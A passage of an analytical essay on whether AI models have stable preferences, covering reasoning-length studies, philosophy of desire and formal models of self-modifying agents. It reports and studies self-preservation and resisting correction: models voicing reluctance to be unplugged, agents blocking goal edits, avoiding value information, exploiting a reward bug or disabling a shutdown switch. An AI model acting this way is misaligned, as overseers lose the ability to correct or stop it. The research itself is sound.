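The researchers first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and policies. These utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Each comparison used the same task twice, once with an outcome the model had ranked high and once with one it had ranked low. A panel of language models judged the work without seeing the promises.

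Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. When the models were directly told to make more effort, their work improved in 25 of the 28 combinations and won 76.8 per cent of comparisons overall, which suggests they had not already been writing as well as they could.

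This is evidence that the rankings are not general goals. A person who strongly wanted a charity to receive money would probably work harder to get it that money. The models may have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, although they did write somewhat worse when the prize would fund something harmful. That effect could reflect training against harmful requests, and it does not depend on any model's own ranking. A behaviourist can accept all the results by saying that each model prefers one outcome to another when someone asks it to choose, but has no corresponding preference about how hard to work. A mentalist has to find another role for the ranking or stop calling it a preference.

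### The same weights with longer to think

The comparison between the columns for GPT-5.4 is closer to the chess program than any comparison between models of different sizes. With reasoning on, the smallest model passed more than twice as many tests as with it off. The most likely explanation is that reasoning helps the model better express a ranking it already has, by giving it a chance to notice that a better version should not lose where a worse one wins.

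But the pass rate measures only whether a ranking is coherent, so a model could become more coherent by settling on a different ranking. It could also work out during its reasoning that consistent answers look better, and give them without having had a preference beforehand. Ajayi and colleagues also changed the prompt's wording when they switched reasoning on, so extra computation was not the only difference.

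Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models fail in consistent ways or at random. They divided a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, if a model attempts a programming task 30 times and its code fails one particular test every time, all of the error on that test comes from bias, and the error-incoherence is zero.

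| Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 of 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 of 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model can look more incoherent because it has improved. This cannot explain the paper's main finding, that errors on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety were more random where the models reasoned or acted for longer, because those were generally the tasks they found harder.

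To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of question difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question. Answers with more than the median amount of reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were much more random. When the researchers set a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and the randomness fell slightly in every model they tested except Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Naturally long reasoning therefore differs from reasoning under a larger budget. The larger budgets resemble a small rise in β, where an agent gets better at pursuing the same goal. The randomness of the naturally long answers is weak evidence about preferences, because an agent can pursue a stable goal erratically.

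Hägele and colleagues link bias to consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and variance to accidents. The first link can fail. In the running example, the chess program plays A every time after a short search, so all of its error is bias, but limited search causes that error, not a wrong goal.

They also ran an experiment with a known goal. They trained networks with about 47,000 to 5 million weights to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that such networks learn the right objective before they can pursue it reliably. Observers can tell goal from skill here only because someone chose the target and could measure the distance to it.

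What a language model favours can also affect how long it reasons. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines numerical estimates in which a model's values may favour one side of a threshold. In most models, apart from the Qwen family, longer reasoning went with less bias. For Claude Opus 4.7 this held in eight of nine questions. This correlation does not establish that reasoning corrected the bias, because models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of the threshold. Stopping early on favoured answers and continuing on others would produce many short, biased answers, whether or not reasoning makes a model more objective. Unlike the chess program's budget, the stopping point here may depend on what the model favours, so an observer cannot treat length of search as a measure of competence alone.

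Khan and colleagues had models judge pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as a focus on the long or the short term. Asking the models for reasons before the rating caused large shifts in the average rating on three of six cultural dimensions. The weights were the same, but so many other small changes of format also moved the answers that we can't conclude that explaining first revealed a truer preference.

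The results on self-preservation are harder to dismiss as an effect of wording. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked 2025 models questions such as how they would feel about being unplugged because a better assistant was available. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 per cent. For OpenAI's o3 the share rose from 72 to 76 per cent, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at around 71 or 72 per cent. Reasoning length had little clear effect on most of the other safety questions.

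Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny wanting to continue. With a reasoning budget of about 16,000 tokens, it often described reluctance to lose the chance to help people, while questioning whether the feeling was real or simulated. One could read the first answer as a stock phrase and the second as the model's considered preference. On that reading, reasoning helped the model express a preference it already had.

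In the same study, longer reasoning sometimes made models less accurate. Gema and colleagues told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as it reasoned for longer. When it predicted students' grades without examples, longer reasoning made it rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. We have no right answer to check against when a model says how it feels about being unplugged, so we can't assume that what it says after longer reasoning is more accurate.

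Reasoning for longer also affects models differently from being larger. Gema and colleagues tested models on a set of older tasks where larger models do worse, and found very little decline when models reasoned for longer. That fits the difference between changing a model's weights and using the same weights for longer, though it concerns mistakes, not goals. Sonnet 4's answers changed while its weights did not, but this does not establish whether its preferences changed or it expressed the same ones better. Gema and colleagues recorded only what the model wrote about being turned off, and did not try to turn it off.

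## When thinking longer changes the ends themselves

A chess program can't change what counts as a win by searching longer, because the rules of chess determine that. But no rules determine what a person should want from life, and reflection can change what they want. Suppose a lawyer has wanted to become a judge for twenty years, for its own sake rather than for the salary or status. She thinks it through over one winter, and by spring she no longer wants the job, even though she has learned nothing new about judges or her chances of becoming one.

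Her change of preference is easy to explain if she wanted to be a judge in order to reform the law, and then worked out from things she already knew that judges rarely get to do so. She would have lost a derived preference by learning what followed from her beliefs, much as the chess program stopped preferring A. The change is harder to explain if she wanted to be a judge for its own sake.

### A lost desire or a corrected belief

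In *Desire as belief* (1988), David Lewis defended a view named after the philosopher David Hume. Humeans hold that only desires move us to act, and that beliefs tell us how to serve them. Since no belief sets a goal by itself, a Humean will say that the lawyer's fundamental preference changed.

Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a strong version, on which reasoning can lead to a new desire as its conclusion only if it starts from another desire. On this view, either the lawyer reasoned from some other desire, such as a wish to be useful, to the conclusion that she should drop the ambition, or her thinking caused the change without justifying it. Picturing a long flight often enough can put someone off travelling in the second way.

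On a cognitivist reading, judgements about what is good are beliefs, which can be true or false. The lawyer believed that being a judge would be good, but after more thought she stopped believing it and lost the desire too. On this reading, the change was epistemic, like the program's lower estimate for A. This makes good sense of someone who says "I was wrong to want that" rather than "I used to like that". A Humean can reply that the lawyer has a new desire, which makes her disapprove of her old one.

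### Lewis's argument against tying desire to belief

The cognitivist reading requires desires to follow beliefs about the good. Lewis tried to show that in a rational agent they cannot follow them exactly. Let A stand for "she becomes a judge" and Å for "it would be good for her to become a judge". P measures how probable she thinks something is, and V measures how much she desires it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis he attacked is:

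Desire as belief: V(A) = P(Å)

He combined it with a second condition, that learning A is true does not change how much she desires A. If Vₐ is her desire after she learns A, then:

Invariance: Vₐ(A) = V(A)

If desire as belief holds both before and after she learns A, the two conditions give:

P(Å) = V(A) = Vₐ(A) = P(Å given A)

So whether she becomes a judge must tell her nothing about whether it would be good. That may be true at first, but ordinary learning can easily upset it. Suppose she starts with these probabilities:

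| | It would be good | It would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| She becomes a judge | 25% | 25% |
| She does not | 25% | 25% |

A woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she will become a judge (A) and a 50 per cent chance that becoming one would be good (Å), and she treats the two as independent. A friend who knows whether each is true tells her only that at least one of them is. This rules out the case where both are false and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The probability that becoming a judge would be good is now 2/3, but it would fall to 1/2 if she also learned that she would become one. Desire as belief, the view that her desire for something should match the probability that it would be good, requires her desire to fall from 2/3 to 1/2 on that news. Invariance, the view that learning she will get something should not change how much she desires it, requires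 her desire to stay the same. She can satisfy both only by ignoring the ordinary rule for updating probabilities.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that the friend's message mixes facts with values. They describe an agent who treats facts and values as independent, so the probability of any complete state of the world is the probability of its facts times the probability of its values. Learning a plain fact never changes what this agent thinks is good, and both of Lewis's conditions hold before and after.

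If an agent does see a connection between facts and values, Bradley and List see no reason to insist on invariance. After the friend's message, news of the appointment would by itself explain why the message was true, so the lawyer would have less reason to think the appointment is good. It seems reasonable for her to desire it less.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) objects instead that invariance conflicts with Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using. In that theory, anything the lawyer already knows to be true has zero desirability, however much she wanted it before. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also thinks Lewis's argument is unsound, but reports that most of Lewis's critics accept it and try to limit its consequences.

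Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed instead that a rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness, which allows for more than two levels of good. He held that this is consistent with decision theory. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases.

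None of this refutes the cognitivist reading of the lawyer. Even if Lewis was right, he ruled out only an exact match between a desire and a belief, so her desire could still depend more loosely on her beliefs about the good. The argument also supports the Humean less than Lewis hoped. As *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* points out, desire as belief is a claim about what rationality requires, and a Humean can accept that rational people desire what they believe to be good while denying that the belief is what moves them.

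### What she would want if she knew everything

"Good" in Lewis's formula need not mean objectively good. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* notes that Å could mean that becoming a judge would satisfy the lawyer's considered desires. This suggests another reading of her case, on which her real preference was always the one she would have if she were fully informed, so she never really wanted to be a judge and took twenty years to realise it.

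The best-known account of this kind comes from Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*. As Zhuang (2025) summarises it in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, something is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of them would want their actual self to desire it. The account concerns what is good for a person, so treating it as an account of what they really prefer is a further step.

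The blog post *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) retells Railton's example of Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist who can drink milk or water. Water would make him feel better and milk would make him feel worse, whatever he believes, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want water. As he travels more, Lonnie learns that clear drinks help. At first he wants them as a means to feeling better, but eventually he likes them and wants them for their own sake. A Humean would say that he acquired a new fundamental desire, while on the ideal-preference reading his desires came to match an interest he had all along.

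The philosopher David Sobel objected in 1994 that the fully informed self may be impossible. The lawyer's informed self would have to know what each life open to her is like from the inside in order to compare them. But some lives depend on ignorance of others. Someone who has been a famous barrister and a gambler can't experience a sheltered village life as a person who has known nothing else does. The informed self could perhaps forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, but it is hard to see why those memories would produce one reliable ranking. Sobel also suggested that the informed self might regard a return to ordinary ignorance as we regard severe brain damage, and think its actual self better off dead.

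In 1995 Connie Rosati argued that what people can appreciate depends on their personality and concerns. To appreciate very different lives, the lawyer would have to change so much that she might have no reason to treat the resulting person as an authority on her own good. Zhuang makes a similar argument about things that are good for someone in themselves, saying that the account either fails to explain why the person should care what the informed self wants or becomes circular.

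A defender could require less than full information. The lawyer might be a good enough guide to her own preferences after a year of working beside a judge. This standard doesn't need an impossible person who has lived every life, but someone has to choose which improvements to make, and different choices may lead to different answers.

### Different routes to a considered view

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) imagines a robot with a written utility function for making paperclips. We could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence, and use what its programmers wrote to check that it kept the same goal. But we would not need to idealise the robot to find out what it values, because we could read the function. The same is true of the chess program.

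Carlsmith thinks people have a tangle of beliefs, values and habits rather than a utility function. Idealising a person therefore has to create a definite set of values, not just uncover one. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, and contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but would call it an insight afterwards. It is not obvious whether her ideal self should read it. Even if her ideal self had to read everything, the order could matter, because reading the novel first might change her view of every later book.

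A person deciding how to reflect on her values could choose a procedure by her present standards, but these may conflict, and she would have no way to discover that they were mistaken. She could instead use the standards she would have after ideal reflection, but this is circular, because she needs a procedure to find out what they are. Many procedures would also lead her to approve of having used them. For example, someone who brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips could make her grateful for it.

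Carlsmith accepts that the different procedures may converge, or agree closely enough for most purposes. But he doubts that a person can always defer to an ideal self, and thinks people must partly create who they are. If so, the lawyer's decision that winter may not have revealed a preference she already had.

### An error-free chooser inside the person

Economists face a practical version of this problem when they try to measure what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and said how much money they would trade it for, while others chose between a mug and money. The median value of a mug was $7.12 for the students who already had one and $3.12 for the others, although both groups could leave with either a mug or money.

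Many economists treat such differences as mistakes. They try to work out what a person would have chosen with unlimited cognitive ability and full attention, information and self-control. They then use the result as a measure of welfare, an approach called preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach assumes an "inner rational agent", a chooser with consistent preferences who is trapped inside a shell of human psychology.

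"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an ordinary man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria display. The paper compares him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his knowledge, reasoning or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this still does not settle which is better, he can take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without breaking any rule of reasoning. Removing Joe's errors therefore need not reveal a hidden preference between cake and fruit.

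Some choices are clearly mistakes, as Infante and colleagues accept. If two companies sell identical energy, a customer who chooses the more expensive tariff has presumably made an error, because price determines which tariff is better, whatever the customer thinks. Chess is similar, since the result of a game does not depend on the program's evaluation of it. There is no such outside standard for Joe's choice or the lawyer's.

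Infante and colleagues also discuss Savage, whose theory the chess example has relied on, and who changed one of his own preferences by thinking. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage later set out the prizes as if they depended on a draw from 100 tickets:

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
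|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

At first, Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Both gambles in each pair pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so according to his axioms those tickets should not affect his choice. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4, so his two preferences conflicted. He asked himself whether he would rather have $500,000 for certain or a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000, and chose the certain money. He then switched his preference from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and said that he had "corrected an error".

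Savage knew all the odds from the start, so he learned nothing new about the gambles, but he did learn that his preferences conflicted with axioms he accepted. The axioms required him to give up only one of the two preferences, so he could have kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. He used a third choice to decide because he trusted his inclination there more. Infante and colleagues don't object to that, but they see no reason to think it led to the only correct answer. Savage discovered the conflict much as the chess program discovered the attack on its king, but resolving it was closer to making a decision.

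Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends the idea behind purification. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Economists who want preferences to be structurally rational need not assume that anyone has a perfect reasoner inside them. This answers the complaint about psychology. But it doesn't establish which coherent set of preferences a person already has, and Savage could have reached at least two.

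### When a goal no longer fits the world

An agent may also have to revise its goal when it learns that the world is not as it thought. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists and how those things behave. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer determines which states of the world are better.

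De Blanc gives the example of an agent in a corridor that it believes is four squares long. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so it gives the fourth square a utility of 1 and the others 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

"The right end" and "three steps from the left end" described the same square in the old model, but in the new model they describe the fifth and fourth squares respectively. The agent never had to distinguish them, so its old utility function fits both descriptions. De Blanc finds the right end the most plausible translation, but allows that the fourth square is possible at a stretch.

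To choose between translations systematically, de Blanc looks for a function φ that matches each new square to one or more old ones, with probabilities. The utility of a new square is then the average utility of the old squares it matches:

New utility of a square = Σ P(old square given new square) × old utility, summed over the old squares

A second function translates in the other direction. A computer search adjusts both functions so that each model predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one. The new second square matched the old second, the new fourth matched the old third, and the new middle square was split almost equally between the old second and third. The right end therefore kept its utility of 1, and every other square had 0.

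The choice of translation is less obvious if we change the goal. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. De Blanc's function gives the five new squares utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent should go to the fourth, which is next to the right end, as the old third square was. But if the agent finds its square by counting from the left, which also worked before, it should go to the new third square. Discovering the extra square gives it no reason to prefer either translation.

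De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and the search found several local optima, which are translations that no small adjustment would improve. The agent could avoid the problem by having a goal about its observations, such as seeing the signal for the right end, because its observations stay the same when its model changes. But it might then interfere with its sensor and never go to the right end.

Learning that the corridor has five squares changes the agent's beliefs. Translating its goal to fit those beliefs is a separate step, and the beliefs and the old goal together may not determine the translation. If the agent had only learned new names for the same four squares, there would be one natural translation, and its preference would clearly have survived. When several translations fit, adopting any one of them makes the agent's preference more specific than it was.

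### Telling learning from change

When someone endorses a correction afterwards, as Savage did, that is a sign that they have learned what they want. On its own it is weak evidence, because the brainwashed paperclip enthusiast would endorse the change too. The lawyer's endorsement is stronger evidence if she would have agreed in the autumn that a winter's reflection was a good way to find out what she wanted, and would have accepted either result. The altruist who refuses to open the novel has given no such agreement.

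It also matters whether the change depended on the considerations she thought about. If the winter left her so exhausted that she would have given up any ambition, she learned nothing about this one. Carlsmith discusses a test of this kind but notes that it would rule out too much. People grow attached to whichever town they grow up in, and we don't usually call that brainwashing.

Another test is whether different routes of reflection lead to the same conclusion. Imagine a hundred copies of the lawyer as she was in the autumn, each going over the same considerations in a different order. If 95 of them give up the ambition, the result depended mainly on what she was already like, which supports the view that she already had a considered preference to discover. If half give it up, half keep it, and all of them endorse their conclusions, the result depended on the order of her thoughts. It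 would then be more accurate to say that reflection changed her preference, or gave her one where she had none. De Blanc's search does poorly on this test because it started from random values and did not always reach the same translation.

Copies that take different routes can end up agreeing without having learned anything. A sufficiently addictive drug, for example, would bring nearly all of them to the same new desire. Their agreement is also consistent with both the Humean and the cognitivist views, since the 95 copies may have seen the same truth about a judge's life or lost the same desire because they share a temperament. Agreement among people who began with very different desires would be stronger evidence for cognitivism, although a Humean could still attribute it to what human beings have in common.

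## Would an agent that wants to keep its preferences want to become stronger?

The chess program in the running example cannot set its own search time. A more capable agent might be able to give itself more time, rewrite its search code, or change what it counts as a win. Suppose the program could do these things and wanted to keep its preferences. Whether it should adopt the long search depends on what those preferences are.

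If the preferences the program wants to keep are its present choices, it has to go on playing A in this position, because it now chooses A over B. If they are its goals, it has to go on trying to win, and may play whichever move gives it the best chance. In the earlier forecast of what further search would find, searching raised the expected chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.80 if the program could switch to B, and left it at 0.70 if the program had to play A.

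The long search is therefore useless to an agent that must play A. If the agent acted on what the search found, it would lose a preference it wanted to keep, so it does best to refuse the search. The agent that wants to win should adopt the search, even though it may have to give up A, because it only preferred A as a way to win.

An agent that protects its choices could still accept some improvements. It could adopt faster code that finds the same moves, which helps in a timed game. The tic-tac-toe program could fill in the positions missing from its table. But the chess program already has a move for every position, so it cannot choose better moves without changing some of its current ones.

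If a behaviourist treats the compute budget as part of the circumstances, the program already prefers B when given a long search, so adopting the long search doesn't change its preferences. This argument only covers extra time. If a programmer adds alpha-beta pruning and the program then finds the attack within its old time limit, its choice at that budget has changed, and so, on this view, has its preference.

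This does not commit martinkunev to predicting that agents will refuse to improve. The behaviourist account defines preferences but does not imply that agents try to keep them. Under this account, a program that plays A today and accepts an upgrade that will make it play B tomorrow has just made two choices.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The best-known argument that agents will protect their preferences comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008). In *The Basic AI Drives*, he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their preferences and improve themselves unless something counteracts these tendencies.

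Omohundro explained the reasoning in a talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, a single improvement can help it play better for its whole future. But a change that subtly altered its goal would also last, and would lead to a future that is bad by the robot's present standards. The robot therefore has reason to study itself closely before it modifies anything, and to state its goal clearly enough for later versions to pursue it. Omohundro doubted that barriers would stop such a system from improving itself. If its designers made it averse to editing its own code, it might build another machine to do the forbidden calculations.

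This argument depends on the goal-based account of preferences. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, and the robot judges every proposed change by that goal. If its preferences were only a pattern in its moves, it would have nothing to judge the changes by.

Omohundro also appeals to the expected utility theorem, which he takes to show that an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it maximises some utility function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without ending up better off. He expects a self-improving system to remove such flaws from itself.

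However, behaving as if one maximises a utility function is much easier than having a goal like the robot's. The LessWrong post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that one can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) do this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, using a reward function like the greedy planner's, which rewards only the moves the agent already plays.

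Suppose a program really did choose its moves to maximise such a function, built from the moves it makes after a short search. The function would assign 1 to playing A in our position and 0 to playing B, whatever happened later in the game. The program would have a goal in the full mentalist sense, and it would refuse the long search to protect that goal. Protecting a goal therefore leads to self-improvement only if the goal concerns something beyond the agent's own moves, such as the result of the game.

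An interpretationist can also use an agent's decisions about its own upgrades as evidence of its preferences. If a program accepts more search time but refuses to let anyone change its score for a win, "it wants to win" fits those decisions much better than "it wants to play A". The reversed planner would make the same decisions, so the interpretationist still has to assume, as usual, that the program is competent.

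### Three agents and a bug

Everitt and colleagues tested the argument for goal protection mathematically. In their model, one part of the agent's action at each step affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time.

Their example is a chess agent that submits moves as text and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it instead submit a command replacing its utility function with one that returns 1 in every situation. Whether it uses the bug depends on whether it judges the future by its present utility function or by the one it will have then, and on whether it takes into account that it will act differently once modified.

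Suppose the agent wins 60 per cent of its games now, and would win only 5 per cent after the change because it would no longer care which moves it played. The three kinds of agent would value each option as follows, per game:

| Agent | Value of leaving the utility function alone | Value of using the bug | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic (judges by its future utility function) | 0.6 | 1 | Uses the bug |
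| Ignorant (judges by its present one, but expects to act as it does now) | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic (judges by its present one, and expects to act differently) | 0.6 | 0.05 | Leaves the bug alone |

All three agents begin with the same utility function, but only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goal. The ignorant agent may damage itself by accident because it sees no difference between the options. Everitt and colleagues warn that a hedonistic agent could, at worst, end up caring only about surviving to enjoy its constant reward. Omohundro's argument therefore holds for agents that can foresee the effects of a modification and judge those effects by their present goals.

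Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will make equally good choices, judged by its original utility function, in the situations it reaches. An earlier result, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), covered agents that modify themselves only when doing so strictly increases value. The later theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

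The theorem has little bearing on becoming stronger, though, because its agent already acts optimally given its beliefs. No change of policy could help it choose better, and at most it could reach the same decisions faster. The chess program has much to gain after a short search, but it has to judge a successor whose moves it cannot foresee, since if it could work out what the long search would play, it would hardly need the long search.

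It could instead require proof before changing itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a "Gödel machine" that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that must verify each modification in this way, and places its results among the limits of computability theory. One such limit is Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can tell for every program whether it behaves in a certain way, unless all programs do or none do. Some changes can still be easy to check, such as increasing the search time without altering the rest of the code.

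### Small errors over a long future

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model of self-modification but drops the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. The agent's first choice, including its choice of which policy to use next, can fall short of the best one by up to a small amount, ε.

The agent also discounts the future. Each step's utility, between 0 and 1, counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is less than 1. Tětek and colleagues show that at step t, the modified agent's expected future utility can have fallen below what its original policy would achieve from there by as much as:

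Largest loss at step t = ε / γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1 / (1 − γ)

The maximum is all the utility there is to lose. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limits are:

| Step | Largest loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.4 |
| 41 | 6.8 |
| 45 and later | 10 |

The loss can grow because the agent gives little weight to losses far in the future. At step 1, a loss of 0.82 that begins at step 21 counts to the agent as only 0.82 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.1, which is within the permitted error. But the loss is serious for people who care about the distant future as much as the present and gave the agent a discount only to make its calculations manageable.

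Agents with imperfect knowledge do better if they always choose the best action according to that knowledge. If an agent's utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step and its discount factor is 0.9, its loss is at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits for agents with wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong discount factor. The errors do not build up because these agents never adopt a policy that looks worse to them.

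The chess program seems to belong with the agents that choose imperfectly. It had the rules and the position, and an agent that always chose the best action given that information would have found the attack. One could instead call its 0.7 for move A a false belief, since it did play the move it rated highest. A longer search would reduce ε, but halving ε to 0.05 in the example delays a possible total loss only from step 45 to step 52.

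These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit, that nobody corrects it, and that it has no explicit knowledge of how unreliable its choices are. They ask whether an agent with that knowledge would be more reluctant to modify itself. In practice, an imperfect agent's errors might partly cancel out, which a fixed bound on each error does not account for. The result still refutes the assumption that a nearly perfect agent must keep its goal nearly perfectly.

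### Changing a goal in order to serve it

Even an agent that foresees everything correctly may serve its present goal better by adopting a different one. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that this can happen when other agents can see at least part of its utility function and treat it differently as a result.

Suppose a chess program values only wins. Its owner will enter it in 100 games if its code counts a draw as 0.5, and otherwise in only ten. Counting draws would make the program play more safely, so it would win 50 per cent of its games instead of 60. It can therefore expect 10 × 0.6 = 6 wins if it keeps its present utility function and 100 × 0.5 = 50 if it changes it, so the change is better by its present utility function.

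Playing safely while keeping its old utility function would not be enough for the program, because its owner reads the code. Miller and colleagues consider the objection that the old function already ranks safe play higher, so the program has no need to change it. They reply that changing the utility function is sometimes itself part of the best behaviour. In another of their many cases, two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing, and one visibly changes itself so that it would hate to receive less than $80. The other will probably offer it $80. If both have made the same change, neither gets anything.

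Omohundro had already listed this as one of three exceptions to goal protection, along with utility functions that refer to their own stored form and those that take up too much memory. Miller and colleagues think this first exception could be common, particularly among agents of similar power. An agent far stronger than everyone else would have little reason to change its preferences, because it would not need anyone's trust.

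This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the environment's response does not depend on the agent's modifications. That assumption excludes an owner who reads the agent's code and responds to it. When others can respond to the goal itself, an agent that judges by its present goal is no longer guaranteed to keep it.

A series of such changes can turn a goal into its opposite. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, an agent that wants paperclips allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks. To secure each other's trust, both adopt a utility function that values paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They calculate that the extra thumbtacks from peace would outweigh having no paperclips, so they agree.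 Each change was an improvement by the values the agent held at the time, but the first agent now works against its original goal. It could have prevented this by making its new utility function penalise any later change that the original one would reject, but its allies might then have trusted it less.

On the goal-based account, the agent's fundamental preference changed both times, even though it made each change to serve the preference it had before. Unlike the lawyer who reflected on her ambition, the agent did not come to think its old goal was mistaken.

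### Accepting correction

The realistic agent's tendency to preserve its goal becomes a problem if the designers chose the wrong goal. Suppose the chess program counts a draw as 0, and its programmer wants to change this to 0.5. In the earlier example, this edit made the program switch from A to B, which lowers its expected utility from 0.7 to 0.6 under its present scoring. A program that could foresee this effect would have a reason to prevent the edit, but it would still favour a longer search.

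Everitt and colleagues accept that their realistic agent will resist such corrections. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, makes the same point about a chess robot whose owner wants it to play checkers as well. The robot would resist because it would then play less chess. These results support martinkunev's claim that goal-directedness leads away from corrigibility.

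An agent can also resist correction by avoiding information about what it ought to value. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an agent that is unsure whether baking cakes or causing deaths is good, and gives each a probability of one half. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. If it asks its programmer, it will afterwards do whatever it is told is good. Judging by its present, divided values, it counts one cake as 0.5 and three deaths as 1.5:

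Value of asking = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 1.5) = 1

Value of not asking = 1.5

The agent does not ask, and causes three deaths. Like the realistic agent, it resists learning because it judges its future actions by its present values. Armstrong shows that judging each future by the values that would be correct in that future removes this fault, though related ones can remain.

He also outlines an agent that pursues one utility function until an approved change and another afterwards, and that gains nothing by blocking the change or causing it. The agent always has a goal, but it does not protect that goal against the corrections it was built to accept.

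*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a related design, meant to keep agents from resisting being switched off. The agent has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Thornley proves that, under certain other conditions, it will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

Suppose a chess program wins 60 per cent of its games, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off after the first of two games. It could disable the switch and be sure of playing both, but the effort would reduce its chance of winning each game to 50 per cent.

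| | Wins if it plays one game | Wins if it plays two | Average for an ordinary maximiser |
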